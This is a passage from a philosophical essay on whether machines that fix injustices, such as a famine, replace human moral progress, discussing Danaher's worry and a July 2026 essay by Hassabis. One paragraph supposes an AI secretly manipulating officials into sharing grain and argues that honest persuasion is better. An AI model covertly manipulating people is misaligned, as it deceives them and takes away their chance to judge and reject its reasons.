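If a machine ended a famine, the officials who had let people starve would still not have answered for it, and the families of the dead would have received no apology and seen no trial. The survivors would still have no vote, and the government could mistreat them in other ways. They would also depend on whoever controls the machine, and would be as helpless as before if its owner switched it off.

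Some of these losses are practical, and better technology might remove them. Suppose, then, that the machine never breaks down and no one can switch it off. In a neighbouring country, citizens protested until the government shared the grain fairly. People in both countries are equally well fed, but only the neighbouring government has had to accept that its people have a right to the food, while the first country's rulers still don't care whether their people live.

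Someone who thinks only people's welfare matters will see no difference between the two countries, apart from any effects on later welfare. The neighbour probably seems better to most other people. That intuition doesn't prove the neighbour is better, or show how much the difference is worth. Few people who share it would let even one child starve to bring about the fairer outcome, so the advantage of that outcome may be real but worth much less than a life.

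Suppose that, instead of making food, AI secretly manipulated the officials until they shared the grain. They would be doing the right thing, but nobody would have persuaded them that it was right, and the citizens would have won nothing for themselves. If the AI had persuaded the officials with honest reasons, the change would be much more their own. AI can therefore help with moral progress without replacing it, as long as people can understand its reasons and reject them.

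If machines ended one famine, people would also still have plenty of other problems to work on. Danaher's worry becomes serious only if machines deal with one injustice after another and people get used to waiting for them. It is hard to know whether people would. The end of the famine might remove the pressure for reform, but people who are no longer starving also have more strength to protest.

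### Hassabis on questions of value

Hassabis would probably agree with much of this, since he wrote in his July 2026 essay that all of society, not just technologists, should settle questions about values and how the human condition might change. He did not explicitly rule out leaving those questions to AI systems, but doing so would be hard to reconcile with involving everyone.

His essay is less clear about when people should do this work. He says the questions remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges", which suggests that they come second. But he also urges people to use the time before AGI arrives to shape the technology for everyone's benefit, and they can't do that without some idea of what would benefit everyone. A company that builds an AI adviser has to decide how to answer a user who wants help treating someone badly, and if the rest of society hasn't discussed the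 matter by then, the technologists will decide it alone.
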